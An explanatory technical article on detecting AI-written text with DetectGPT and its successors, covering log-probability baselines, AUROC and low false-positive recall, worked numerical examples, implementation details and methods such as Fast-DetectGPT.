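# Detecting AI-written text by perturbation: DetectGPT, its successors and why their results vary

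## The detection task, the simple baselines and the measures of success

Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Many of them use the probability that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, assigns to the passage, because text generated by such a model tends to score differently from text written by a person. In *DetectGPT* (2023), Mitchell, Lee and colleagues proposed a detector that makes small random rewrites of a passage and checks whether the model gives the original a higher probability than the rewrites. Several successors make the same kind of comparison but produce the alternatives differently. Published results for these methods range from almost perfect separation of human and AI text to no better than guessing, and simpler scores that need no rewriting sometimes do as well.

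The demand for detectors comes largely from schools and from people who worry about fabricated news. Readers are poor judges without tools. In *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), 35 students in a university language-processing class tried to tell real texts from generated ones and were right 54% of the time. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes a Cornell survey in which readers found hand-picked fake news from GPT-2, the company's model of that year, about as credible as real New York Times articles.

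Wrong accusations also cause harm. Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, describes a test in which seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English writers. DetectGPT was not among the seven, so the result is a reason for caution about detectors in general but doesn't measure DetectGPT's performance. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that an investigator can trace a copied paragraph to its source, whereas a detector produces only a number, and a university can accuse a student on that number alone.

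### From tokens to log probability

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score an existing passage, the program looks up the probability the model gives to the token at each position.

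The probability of the whole passage is the product of these next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For a passage of a few hundred tokens this product is extremely small, so detectors take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum called the passage's log probability. The sum is never positive, and values nearer zero mean more probable text. Each extra token lowers the sum, so comparing passages of different lengths requires the average per token. Some papers report the negative of this average and call it log-perplexity. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) notes that training lowers this quantity, which is one reason to expect a model to give its own output a low log-perplexity.

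### Four scores that need no rewriting

Gehrmann and colleagues built their tool around three statistics: the probability of each word, its rank among the model's predictions, and the entropy of the prediction. They reasoned that a program producing fluent text mostly picks words the model ranks highly, while people more often pick lower-ranked ones. In their sample, human-written texts used words from outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as generated texts did. Mitchell and colleagues compared DetectGPT with these three scores and with a fourth, the logarithm of the rank.

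A small example shows how to compute all four. Suppose a passage opens with "Yesterday" and continues with five tokens, "the", "old", "dog", "slept" and a full stop. "Yesterday" has no context before it, so scoring starts with "the". The probabilities below are invented, the toy model has at most four candidates at each position, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Candidates' probabilities, highest first | Probability of this token | Log probability | Rank | Log rank | Entropy |
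|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1 | 0 | 1.03 |
| old | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.28 |
| dog | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.36 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| slept | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.20 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| . | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average | | | −0.93 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.00945. The logarithm of this product is −4.66, and dividing it by five gives an average log probability of −0.93. The likelihood baseline classifies the passage as machine-written if this average is above a threshold. The rank and log-rank baselines use the average rank, 1.8, and the average log rank, 0.42, and classify the passage as machine-written if the value is below a threshold.

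If the writer had used the model's top-ranked token instead of "old" and nothing else changed, the average log probability would rise to −0.66, the average rank would fall to 1.2 and the average log rank would fall to 0.14. All three changes would make the passage look more machine-written. The logarithm matters because real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens. One token ranked 5,000th instead of first would add about 1,000 to the average rank of this five-token passage, far outweighing the other four tokens, but would add only 1.7 to the average log rank.

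Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a position, whichever token comes next. For "the" it is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.03. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one candidate has an entropy close to zero. Researchers disagree about whether low or high entropy indicates generated text. Gehrmann and colleagues expected the model to make confident, low-entropy predictions on generated text, and *MGTBench* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes the baseline that way. Mitchell and colleagues found the opposite more often than not, so they treat high entropy as the sign of generated text.

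### What the detector has to decide, and what it has to work with

DetectGPT tests whether a particular language model, called the source model, generated a passage. This is a narrower question than whether the passage came from a person or from any language model. In the white-box setting, the detector can score the passage with the source model itself, which requires access only to the model's log probabilities, not its parameters. In the black-box setting, the source model is unknown or its owner does not release probabilities, as was already the case with ChatGPT in 2023, so the detector has to score the passage with a different model.

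Some detection papers use these words differently. *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) applies "black-box" to classifiers that learn from a model's outputs alone. In *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, 2024), "white-box" means that the detector also has the prompt that produced the text.

All four baselines are zero-shot, like DetectGPT. They use an existing language model without further training on labelled examples. The alternative is to train a classifier on large collections of human and machine text, and such classifiers did better at first on GPT-2's output. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports 83% to 85% accuracy for a threshold on total probability when the generator chose each token from its 40 most likely candidates. A simple classifier using the frequencies of words and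 word pairs reached 93% on text that the largest GPT-2 model generated in the same way, and a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa reached about 95% on text from the same GPT-2 model.

The case for zero-shot methods is that trained classifiers tend to overfit to the topics and models in their training data and may need retraining for a new source model. Zero-shot detectors avoid this training but still need some labelled text, because someone has to choose the threshold, usually from the scores of texts known to be human.

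### The usual test

Most of the early evidence comes from one experimental design. Mitchell and colleagues took human passages from three main datasets: XSum, which contains BBC news articles; SQuAD, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia paragraphs; and WritingPrompts, which contains stories posted on Reddit in reply to prompts. They chose these to represent fake news, academic essays and creative writing. They gave the source model the first 30 tokens of each passage and let it continue, sampling from its unaltered distribution. The detector then had to separate equal numbers of human and machine texts, with 150 to 500 examples depending on the experiment. Su and colleagues used the same design with 300 pairs.

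The shared opening keeps the comparison fair in one respect, because each machine text starts on the same subject as its human partner, so a detector gains little from recognising topics. However, it is less representative of how people now use these systems, for example when a student gives a chatbot an instruction. Later benchmarks imitate this use. In one, He and colleagues asked models to write an essay, story or news article of a given length. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave chat models requests built around the title of a human document.

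The detector normally sees the answer without the prompt, which affects any score that depends on probability. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. If a model is prompted for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, its text is quite probable given the prompt but very improbable without it, so the likelihood baseline tends to classify the text as human-written. The prompt "1, 2, 3," has the reverse effect, because the continuation "4, 5, 6" is highly probable even when a person writes it.

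### AUROC

A detector gives each text a score, and its error rates depend on where the user sets the threshold. Researchers usually avoid choosing one by reporting AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text.

If three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine machine–human pairs. The machine text at 0.9 scores higher than all three human texts, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The machine text therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

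A value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the texts in the wrong order more often than not. Mitchell and colleagues measured 0.37 for the entropy baseline on GPT-2's stories, counting high entropy as the sign of machine text. Counting low entropy as the sign would have given 0.63 from the same scores, so entropy figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same direction.

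### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

In the six-text example, a user who wanted no false accusations would have to set the threshold at 0.8 or above, and would catch only one machine text in three. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of machine texts that a detector catches when the tester sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of human texts, such as 5% or 1%, scores above it.

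Two detectors with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of machine texts at a low false-positive rate. For example, given 100 human and 100 machine texts, detector A might score ten human texts above every machine text and the other 90 below every machine text. Detector B might score 90 machine texts above every human text and the other ten below every human text. Each orders 90% of the human-machine pairs correctly, so each has an AUROC of 0.90. At a 5% false-positive rate, however, B detects 90% of the machine texts and A detects none, because A's threshold has to sit among the ten top-scoring human texts, above every machine text. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) warns that even two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 may differ substantially in quality for a user.

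AUROC hides the difference because it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight. Rates below 5%, which a school or newspaper would need, make up only a twentieth of that average. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted version that halves the weight with each five-percentage-point rise in the false-positive rate, but plain AUROC is still the usual measure.

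The gap also appears in real data. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested Fast-DetectGPT, a successor of DetectGPT. On text that language models had written directly, it had an AUROC of 0.990 and a recall of 91% at 1% false positives. On human texts that a model had rewritten, its AUROC was 0.874, which still looks respectable, but its recall fell to 31%.

The share of a detector's accusations that are false depends on how many of the texts are machine-written, as well as on its recall and false positive rate. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which a chatbot wrote 1,000, with a detector that has 30% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 300 of the chatbot essays and 90 of the 9,000 that students wrote themselves, so nearly a quarter of the flagged essays are students' own work.

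There is no agreed false positive rate. Dugan and colleagues use 5%, Perrone and Romano 1%, and Hans and colleagues 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Stricter rates need more human texts to set the threshold. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) describes a standard procedure, which sorts the scores of m human texts from low to high, multiplies m by the target rate and rounds down to get k, then flags any text that scores above the (m − k)-th. The rate on new texts can still differ from the target, so the paper also reports the achieved rate. *NormDetect* (2026), which works at 0.1%, uses 3,000 human documents, and 0.1% of those is three. With 150 human texts and a 1% target, k is 1 and the threshold is the second-highest human score, which a single unusual article can change.

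## How DetectGPT tests a passage

The likelihood baseline gives each passage a single score, which may be high because a language model wrote the passage or because a person wrote about a familiar subject in common phrases. DetectGPT compares the passage with slightly altered versions of itself. These versions keep most of its subject and style, so the comparison mainly reflects the exact wording.

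The idea dates from December 2022. According to *Human Writer or AI?* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Alexander Khazatsky, a fellow student and later co-author, asked Mitchell whether there was a way to tell if ChatGPT had written an essay. Mitchell's intuition was that even powerful models slightly and arbitrarily favour some phrasings of an idea over others. Text that a model generates follows these biases, so rephrasing it usually lowers the probability the model assigns to it. Rephrasing a person's text is about as likely to raise that probability as to lower it, because the original doesn't follow the model's biases.

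### The perturbation discrepancy

Mitchell and colleagues turned this intuition into a quantity that they call the perturbation discrepancy:

d(x) = log p(x) − E[log p(x′)]

Here x is the passage, x′ is a perturbation (a slightly rewritten version of x), and p is the probability that the source model assigns to a text. E is the average over all the perturbations that the rewriting procedure could produce. There are too many to enumerate, so DetectGPT estimates the average from a random sample, usually of 100.

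The hypothesis is that d is very likely to be positive if the source model generated the passage, and tends to be close to zero if a person wrote it. This assumes that the perturbations are plausible text. Random replacement words would make almost any passage less probable, whoever wrote it, so a positive d would no longer be evidence that the model generated it. The paper's title calls this idea "probability curvature" because a passage that is more probable than nearly all its close variants sits near a local peak of the model's log probability.

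To test the hypothesis, the researchers had four source models continue the openings of 500 XSum articles. The models were GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with 1.5 billion to 20 billion parameters. Each model then scored the human articles, its own articles and 100 perturbations of each article. The machine articles had consistently larger discrepancies than the human ones for all four models. Stanford HAI describes the plotted results as two bell curves that barely overlap.

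These conditions were favourable because the test was white-box and every text was a news article. The plots are more direct evidence of the gap between human and machine text, which is all that detection requires, than of the claim that human text lies near zero.

The Stanford HAI article reports that DetectGPT identified authorship correctly 95% of the time. The corresponding figure in the paper's abstract is an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, which does not mean that DetectGPT classified 95% of the articles correctly.

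### From passage to score

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes DetectGPT's procedure as three steps: perturbing the passage, scoring all the versions and comparing the scores. The code that Mitchell and colleagues released shows how each step works in practice.

To make one perturbation, the program blanks out randomly chosen two-word spans covering about 15% of the passage. The setting that controls this is 0.3 because the program counts one word of padding on each side of every two-word span. It multiplies the number of words in the passage by 0.3, divides by four and rounds down to get the number of spans. A 150-word passage therefore gets 11 gaps, which remove 22 words. The padding keeps at least one untouched word between neighbouring gaps. A passage of fewer than 14 words gets no gaps, so its perturbations are exact copies and the test has nothing to compare.

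DetectGPT's main experiments masked 15% of the words in a passage and used up to 100 perturbations. The default values in its released script include 30% and ten perturbations. *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series* (2025), which adapts DetectGPT to numerical data, replaces 30% of the tokens and makes ten perturbations, and describes this as the original configuration.

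A mask-filling model then fills the gaps. The standard choice is T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter Google model trained to restore missing stretches of text. It reads the whole passage with its numbered gaps and produces a filling for each. If a gap replaces "a long" in "after a long debate", T5 might produce "a heated", "two hours of" or the original words. The program draws the fillings at random at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If T5 returns too few fillings, the program discards the attempt, chooses new spans and tries again.

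The program repeats this about 100 times, always starting from the original passage, and then has the scoring model compute the log probability of the original and of every perturbation. When T5 changes a word, the probabilities of the unchanged words after it also change. As Bao and colleagues point out, each perturbation therefore needs its own run of the scoring model, even though only about 15% of its tokens differ from the original.

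DetectGPT's formula uses the log probability of the whole text, but its code uses the average log probability per token. This matters because T5 can replace two words with one or with four, so the rewrites differ in length.

Finally, the program subtracts the mean log probability of the perturbations from the log probability of the original, which gives the estimated discrepancy. It then divides the discrepancy by the standard deviation of the perturbations' log probabilities. The user compares the result with a threshold, and a passage that scores above it counts as machine-written.

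### A worked example

The invented numbers below are average log probabilities per token for one machine-written text and one human-written text, with five rewrites of each instead of 100.

| | Machine text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | −2.40 | −3.10 |
| Rewrite 1 | −2.52 | −3.05 |
| Rewrite 2 | −2.61 | −3.18 |
| Rewrite 3 | −2.47 | −3.12 |
| Rewrite 4 | −2.58 | −3.02 |
| Rewrite 5 | −2.50 | −3.16 |
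| Mean of the rewrites | −2.536 | −3.106 |
| Perturbation discrepancy | 0.136 | 0.006 |
| Standard deviation of the rewrites | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Discrepancy divided by standard deviation | 2.4 | 0.1 |

All five rewrites of the machine text are less probable than the original. For the human text, three are less probable and two are more probable, so the differences nearly cancel out. Mitchell and colleagues give 0.1 as a rough threshold for the discrepancy before division. The machine text's discrepancy is 0.136, above the threshold, and the human text's is 0.006, far below it.

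The likelihood baseline would also have ranked this pair correctly, because −2.40 is higher than −3.10. The two methods would disagree on a plainly worded human text with a log probability of −2.30 per token and rewrites that average −2.31. The likelihood baseline would rank this text as more machine-like than the machine text in the table, because its log probability is higher. DetectGPT would classify it as human, because the discrepancy is only 0.01. Whether DetectGPT is worth the extra work depends on how often real passages behave like this one.

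The example also shows why five rewrites are too few. The standard error of their mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of five, which is 0.026 for the machine text. Its discrepancy exceeds the threshold by 0.036, or about 1.4 standard errors, so a different five rewrites could plausibly put it below the threshold. With 100 rewrites of the same spread, the standard error would be 0.006, and the same margin would be about six standard errors. More rewrites reduce this sampling error but can't prevent misclassification of a passage whose true discrepancy is on the wrong side of the threshold.

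### What the discrepancy is divided by

Dividing the discrepancy by the standard deviation accounts for how much the rewrites' log-probabilities vary. A discrepancy of 0.12 becomes a score of 2.4 if the standard deviation is 0.05, but only 0.4 if it is 0.30. In the second case, many rewrites would be more probable than the original. Mitchell and colleagues found that this normalisation typically adds about 0.02 to the AUROC, and they used it in their experiments.

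The normalised score is the passage's distance from the average rewrite, measured in units of the typical variation between rewrites. The code labels it "z", as in a statistical test, but a score of 2.4 doesn't correspond to a fixed significance level. Adding more rewrites makes the score more stable but doesn't tend to make it larger.

The threshold of 0.1 doesn't apply to the normalised score, so users of that score have to set a new one. The human text in the example has a normalised score of 0.09 before rounding, and a human text with only a slightly larger discrepancy would cross 0.1.

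In the paper's text and the released code, the divisor is the standard deviation. The printed pseudocode instead calculates a variance, written σ², and then divides by √σ, which is literally the square root of the standard deviation.

The choice of divisor can change which of two passages looks more machine-written. Suppose passage A has a discrepancy of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, while passage B has 0.18 and 0.09. Dividing by the standard deviation gives A a score of 2.5 and B a score of 2.0, so A ranks higher. Dividing by the square root of the standard deviation gives A 0.5 and B 0.6, so B ranks higher. Someone who programmed DetectGPT from the pseudocode could therefore get a different AUROC from the same texts.

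The pseudocode and the code also calculate the variance of k perturbations differently. The pseudocode divides the summed squared deviations by k − 1, while the code divides by k. This makes all the code's scores larger by the same proportion, about 12% with five perturbations and 0.5% with 100, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

Later papers also define DetectGPT's score differently. Bao and colleagues define it as the plain difference, whereas *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) divides the difference by a measure of spread. The released program calculates an AUROC for each version, so a result labelled "DetectGPT" could refer to either.

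### Where chance enters

A passage's score depends partly on chance, because the program picks which spans to blank out at random and T5 samples the words that fill them. Running the test again with a different seed changes both the spans and the words, so a passage close to the threshold can receive a different verdict. The likelihood baseline doesn't vary this way, because the same model gives the same passage the same probability each time, apart from tiny numerical differences.

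A published AUROC also depends on which human passages the researchers chose to test and which of many possible continuations the source model generated for each. Both affect the likelihood baseline's AUROC as well as DetectGPT's.

To select human passages, the code from Mitchell and colleagues first removes duplicates. For the three main datasets, it prioritises texts of more than 250 words. It shuffles them, takes up to 5,000, discards any longer than 512 T5 tokens and uses the first few hundred that remain. After generating the continuations, it cuts the longer text in each pair to the same word count as the shorter one.

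The code fixes the seeds for all of this, using 0 to shuffle the human passages, 42 to generate the machine texts and 0 to make the perturbations. Rerunning the program with the same software and hardware should give nearly the same AUROC. This helps anyone checking the calculation, but measuring how much the AUROC would vary with other articles, continuations or perturbations requires changing the seeds.

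Each machine text opens with 30 tokens of human writing, which the program was given to continue. On the main datasets, the program stops when the text reaches 200 tokens in total, so a person wrote at least 15% of every passage that counts as machine-written there.

The claim that the main machine texts come from the source model's unaltered distribution may also be wrong, because the program doesn't specify how many candidate tokens to keep at each position. According to Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for the software library that generates the text, the library keeps only the 50 most probable tokens by default, unless the user or the model's own configuration sets another number. If that default applied in 2023, the generated part of the machine texts contained no token from outside the top 50, which would probably make the texts easier to detect for any method based on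 probability or rank. It would also make the main experiments very similar to the separate ones in which the researchers deliberately kept the top 40. The same default would limit T5's choice of fillings.

### What the user chooses

The main choices appear below, with both the settings from the scripts for the paper's main experiments and the program's defaults.

| Choice | Main experiments | Program default |
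|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | The source model | The source model, GPT-2 medium |
| Mask-filling model | T5-3B, or T5-11B for GPT-NeoX | T5-large |
| Share of words masked | 15% | 15% |
| Length of each span | 2 words | 2 words |
| Perturbations per passage | 1, 10 and 100, in separate runs | 1 and 10, in separate runs |
| Pairs of human and machine texts | 500, or 312 for SQuAD | 200 |

The program's default settings use a smaller mask-filling model than the main results did, and at most a tenth as many perturbations. A poor result with these settings is therefore weak evidence against the published configuration.

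In the black-box setting, the user has to choose another model to do the scoring in place of the source model. The user also decides whether to normalise the discrepancy and where to set the threshold.

### The cost in model calls

With N perturbations, DetectGPT needs N + 1 runs of the scoring model, one for the original and one for each rewrite. *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model* (2023) notes that N is usually at least 100 and that this becomes prohibitively expensive with commercial models. At N = 100, the scoring model has to score 101 texts for each passage and the mask-filling model has to produce 100 rewrites, whereas the likelihood baseline scores only the original. Processing several rewrites together saves time but doesn't reduce the number of texts to process.

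Bao and colleagues timed DetectGPT on an A100 graphics processor. Testing XSum articles from five source models took 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours, even with the 100 perturbations grouped into ten batches. If each of the five runs covered 500 human and 500 machine articles, as in their accuracy experiments, that is about 16 seconds per article.

Scoring through a paid service adds a charge for every rewrite. For GPT-3, which was available only through OpenAI's interface, Mitchell and colleagues' scripts use at most 75 perturbations and 150 pairs of texts per dataset. According to a comment in the code, OpenAI counted each token twice when the user requested the probabilities of an existing text. At that rate, scoring one 200-token passage and its 75 rewrites used about 30,000 tokens.

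## What the successors changed

Later methods change different parts of DetectGPT's procedure. Some keep the rewrites but calculate another statistic from them, or reduce the number that the scoring model has to evaluate. Fast-DetectGPT drops the rewriting and calculates the average probability of alternative texts. Of two methods from 2026, one changes the order of the sentences and the other changes how much context the scoring model receives.

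### Ranks in place of probabilities

Su and colleagues proposed two scores based on the log rank of each token. The first, normalised perturbed log-rank (NPR), uses the same kind of T5 rewrites as DetectGPT, 50 per passage in their experiments:

NPR = (average log rank of the rewrites) / (log rank of the original passage)

Rewriting tends to replace a word with one lower in the model's list of predictions, which raises the log rank and puts the ratio above 1. Su and colleagues expect this effect in both human and machine text, but expect it to be stronger in machine text. Mitchell and colleagues had expected no consistent change in human text. Detection can work under either assumption if the gap between the two kinds of text is large.

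Because NPR is a ratio, it also depends on the passage's log rank before any rewriting. Suppose a machine text has an average log rank of 0.80 and its rewrites average 1.00, while a human text has 1.60 and its rewrites average 1.80. The log rank rises by 0.20 in both cases, so the difference alone can't separate them. NPR equals 1 plus the rise divided by the original log rank, which gives 1.25 for the machine text and 1.125 for the human text. NPR therefore combines a perturbation test with the log-rank baseline, and an advantage over DetectGPT could come from either.

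The second score, the log-likelihood log-rank ratio (LRR), needs no rewrites:

LRR = −(sum of the log probabilities) / (sum of the log ranks)

The five-token passage from the baselines example, "the old dog slept" and a full stop, has log probabilities that sum to −4.66 and log ranks that sum to 2.08, so its LRR is 2.2. Replacing "old" with the model's top-ranked token shrinks the log-probability sum by 30%, to −3.28, and the log-rank sum by two-thirds, to 0.69, which raises LRR to 4.7. Su and colleagues suggest that machine text usually has the higher LRR because its log rank differs from that of human text more clearly than its log probability does.

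Both scores are undefined if every token in the passage is the model's top-ranked token, because the log rank is then zero. In the white-box setting, text generated by always selecting the source model's top-ranked token would come close to this case.

LRR takes about as much compute as the likelihood baseline because the scoring model processes the passage only once, so it is a useful check on the perturbation methods. Su and colleagues mainly compared it with other scores that need no rewrites, reasoning that perturbation methods usually perform better but take longer. However, LRR beat both DetectGPT and NPR in some of their tests.

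### Estimating the scores of most rewrites

Rewrites of the same passage share most of their wording, so the log probability of one is a good guide to that of another. *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model* uses the source model to score a few rewrites and estimates the scores of the rest.

The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at an unmeasured point from the values at similar points and gives each prediction a variance. Here the points are texts, and the values are their log probabilities. The similarity between two texts is:

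k(x, x′) = α × BertScore(x, x′) + β

BertScore compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their tokens. The program fits α, β and a noise level separately for each passage. The Gaussian process has to approximate the source model only for texts very close to that passage, which is much easier than approximating it in general.

T5 first produces all the rewrites, as in DetectGPT. The source model scores the original passage and one random rewrite, and the program fits the Gaussian process to these two values. It then finds the rewrite whose prediction has the largest variance, has the source model score it, and fits the process again. It repeats these steps until it reaches its query limit or meets another stopping rule, such as the largest variance falling below a set level. Finally, it uses the fitted process to estimate the log probabilities of all the rewrites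 and calculates the perturbation discrepancy from these estimates.

For example, suppose rewrites A and B change the same phrase in similar ways, while rewrite C changes a different sentence. Once the source model has scored A, the prediction for B has a smaller variance than the prediction for C, so the program chooses C next. For given values of α, β and the noise level, the variance depends only on how similar the texts are, not on their log probabilities. The method therefore spreads its queries over different kinds of rewrite rather than looking for the ones that would best distinguish human from machine text.

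The method reduces queries to the source model, but T5 still has to produce every rewrite, and the program has to calculate BertScore many times. The method is therefore most attractive when the source model is very large or its owner charges for each query.

### Choosing which words to replace

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does DetectGPT Fully Utilize Perturbation?* that randomly choosing which words to blank out adds noise and may destroy relationships between the people and things a text mentions. For instance, if an article names a minister four times and T5 changes the name in one place, the article's likelihood probably drops whoever wrote it, so the drop is weak evidence of authorship.

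Pecola, a detector by Liu and colleagues, avoids masking important words. It scores every token with an extended version of YAKE, a keyword-finding algorithm that gives more important words lower scores. It never masks tokens that score below a threshold, and it masks each of the others with a fixed probability. A model such as T5 or RoBERTa then fills the gaps. Liu and colleagues report that this selective masking also improved DetectGPT.

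The rest of Pecola is very different from DetectGPT, which compares log probabilities with a threshold. Liu and colleagues add the masked and refilled texts to a labelled training set and train a classifier on it. Part of the training is contrastive, meaning it pulls together the classifier's internal representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of human and machine texts. Important tokens receive extra weight. Pecola is therefore not zero-shot, and its accuracy mostly shows how useful rewrites are as extra training data. The experiments that put selective masking into DetectGPT are better evidence on whether the choice of words to mask matters to the perturbation test.

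### Fast-DetectGPT: calculation in place of rewriting

The likelihood baseline uses only the probability of the token that appears at each position. Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao and colleagues, also uses the probabilities of the tokens that could have appeared instead, which the scoring model has calculated anyway.

The method defines the probability of a sequence of alternative tokens x̃, given the passage x, as:

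p(x̃ | x) = p(x̃₁) × p(x̃₂ | x₁) × … × p(x̃ₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each alternative token depends on the passage's earlier tokens, not on the other alternatives. In "Yesterday the old dog", the alternatives to "dog" are tokens that could follow "Yesterday the old", even if the program has drawn "postman" as the alternative to "old". Together, the alternatives often wouldn't form a sensible sentence, but this is harmless because the scoring model never processes them as a single text.

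The score, called conditional probability curvature, is:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ̃) / σ̃

Here μ̃ and σ̃ are the mean and standard deviation of log p(x̃ | x) over the alternatives. By default, the program draws 10,000 independent alternatives at each position, which takes one line of code and no further runs of the model. The model that supplies the alternatives, called the sampling model, can be the scoring model or a different one.

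Fast-DetectGPT's formula resembles DetectGPT's normalised discrepancy, but the comparison is different. In DetectGPT, T5 replaces about 15% of the words, using the text on both sides of each gap. Fast-DetectGPT evaluates alternatives to every token, using only the text before it. Bao and colleagues also propose a different hypothesis, that language models tend to choose more probable tokens than people do in the same context, because people choose words to express a meaning or intention.

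### The exact solution

Drawing alternatives is unnecessary, because the positions are independent and the program can calculate the mean and variance at each one directly. If q is the sampling model's probability and p the scoring model's, then for position j:

μ̃ⱼ = Σ q(v) log p(v)

σ̃ⱼ² = Σ q(v) (log p(v))² − μ̃ⱼ²

The sums run over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditional on the passage up to position j. Adding the means over all positions gives μ̃, and adding the variances gives σ̃². Bao and colleagues found that this exact version was about 10% faster than drawing 10,000 alternatives, with almost identical accuracy.

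The first three scored tokens of the earlier example show the calculation when one model does both the sampling and the scoring. The candidates' probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first position; 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second; and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the third.

| Token | Its probability | Its log probability | Mean log probability of the alternatives | Difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
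| the | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.03 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| old | 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.28 | −1.02 | 0.18 |
| dog | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.80 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Sum | | −3.35 | −3.11 | −0.24 | 0.81 |

The mean for "the" is 0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −1.03. The standard deviation for the three tokens together is √0.81 = 0.90, so the curvature is −0.24 / 0.90 = −0.27. These tokens are slightly less probable than typical draws from the model. If the second token had been the model's top choice and nothing else had changed, the difference would have been 1.15 and the curvature 1.27.

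### Likelihood plus entropy

The means in the table are the negatives of the entropies in the earlier baseline example (1.03, 1.28 and 0.80). This is always true when one model does both jobs, because entropy is the average negative log probability of a token drawn from the model's predictions. Bao and colleagues point out that the numerator of their score is then the passage's log probability plus its total entropy, which is −3.35 + 3.11 = −0.24 in the example. They hadn't expected such a simple combination of two old baselines to be competitive.

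Adding the entropy corrects for how hard each token is to predict. If the model gives five surnames a probability of 0.2 each, the log probability is −1.61 whichever one appears. Under the likelihood baseline, that low value makes the passage look more human. Fast-DetectGPT compares it with the expected log probability, which is also −1.61, so the difference is zero. A machine-written article full of hard-to-predict names is therefore less likely to pass as human.

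In its exact form, Fast-DetectGPT doesn't rewrite the passage. It takes the passage's log likelihood, subtracts the expected log probability and divides by the expected spread. If it beats the plain likelihood baseline, that supports making the correction, but it isn't evidence that rewriting a passage adds information beyond its likelihood.

When the sampling and scoring models differ, the identity no longer holds exactly. The second term is then the cross-entropy between the two models, which measures how improbable one model's typical choices are according to the other. Bao and colleagues used GPT-J for sampling and GPT-Neo 2.7B for scoring in their main black-box tests. This arrangement requires running both models, and they must share a vocabulary.

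Fast-DetectGPT processed the XSum articles in 233 seconds, about 340 times as fast as DetectGPT, which took 22 hours.

### What machine text should score

The formula also predicts the average score for some machine text. Suppose a model generates a passage by sampling from its unaltered distribution, and the detector uses the same model for both sampling and scoring. Every token in the passage is then a random draw from the same distribution as the alternatives. Some tokens will be more probable than the average alternative and others less, but the expected difference is zero.

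Bao and colleagues observed curvatures of around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text. In this setting, machine text can average well above zero only if the generation process favoured probable tokens more than the model's own distribution does. The default in Hugging Face's library, which keeps only the 50 most probable tokens, would have this effect if they used it to generate their data. For text sampled without such a restriction, the detector would work only if human text scored clearly below zero.

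*AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the zero average to set a threshold. For long passages that the scoring model itself generated, the score approximately follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A user who is willing to miss 5% of these machine texts can therefore use a threshold of −1.64 without collecting machine texts to calibrate it. This threshold does not limit false accusations, which depend on how human texts score.

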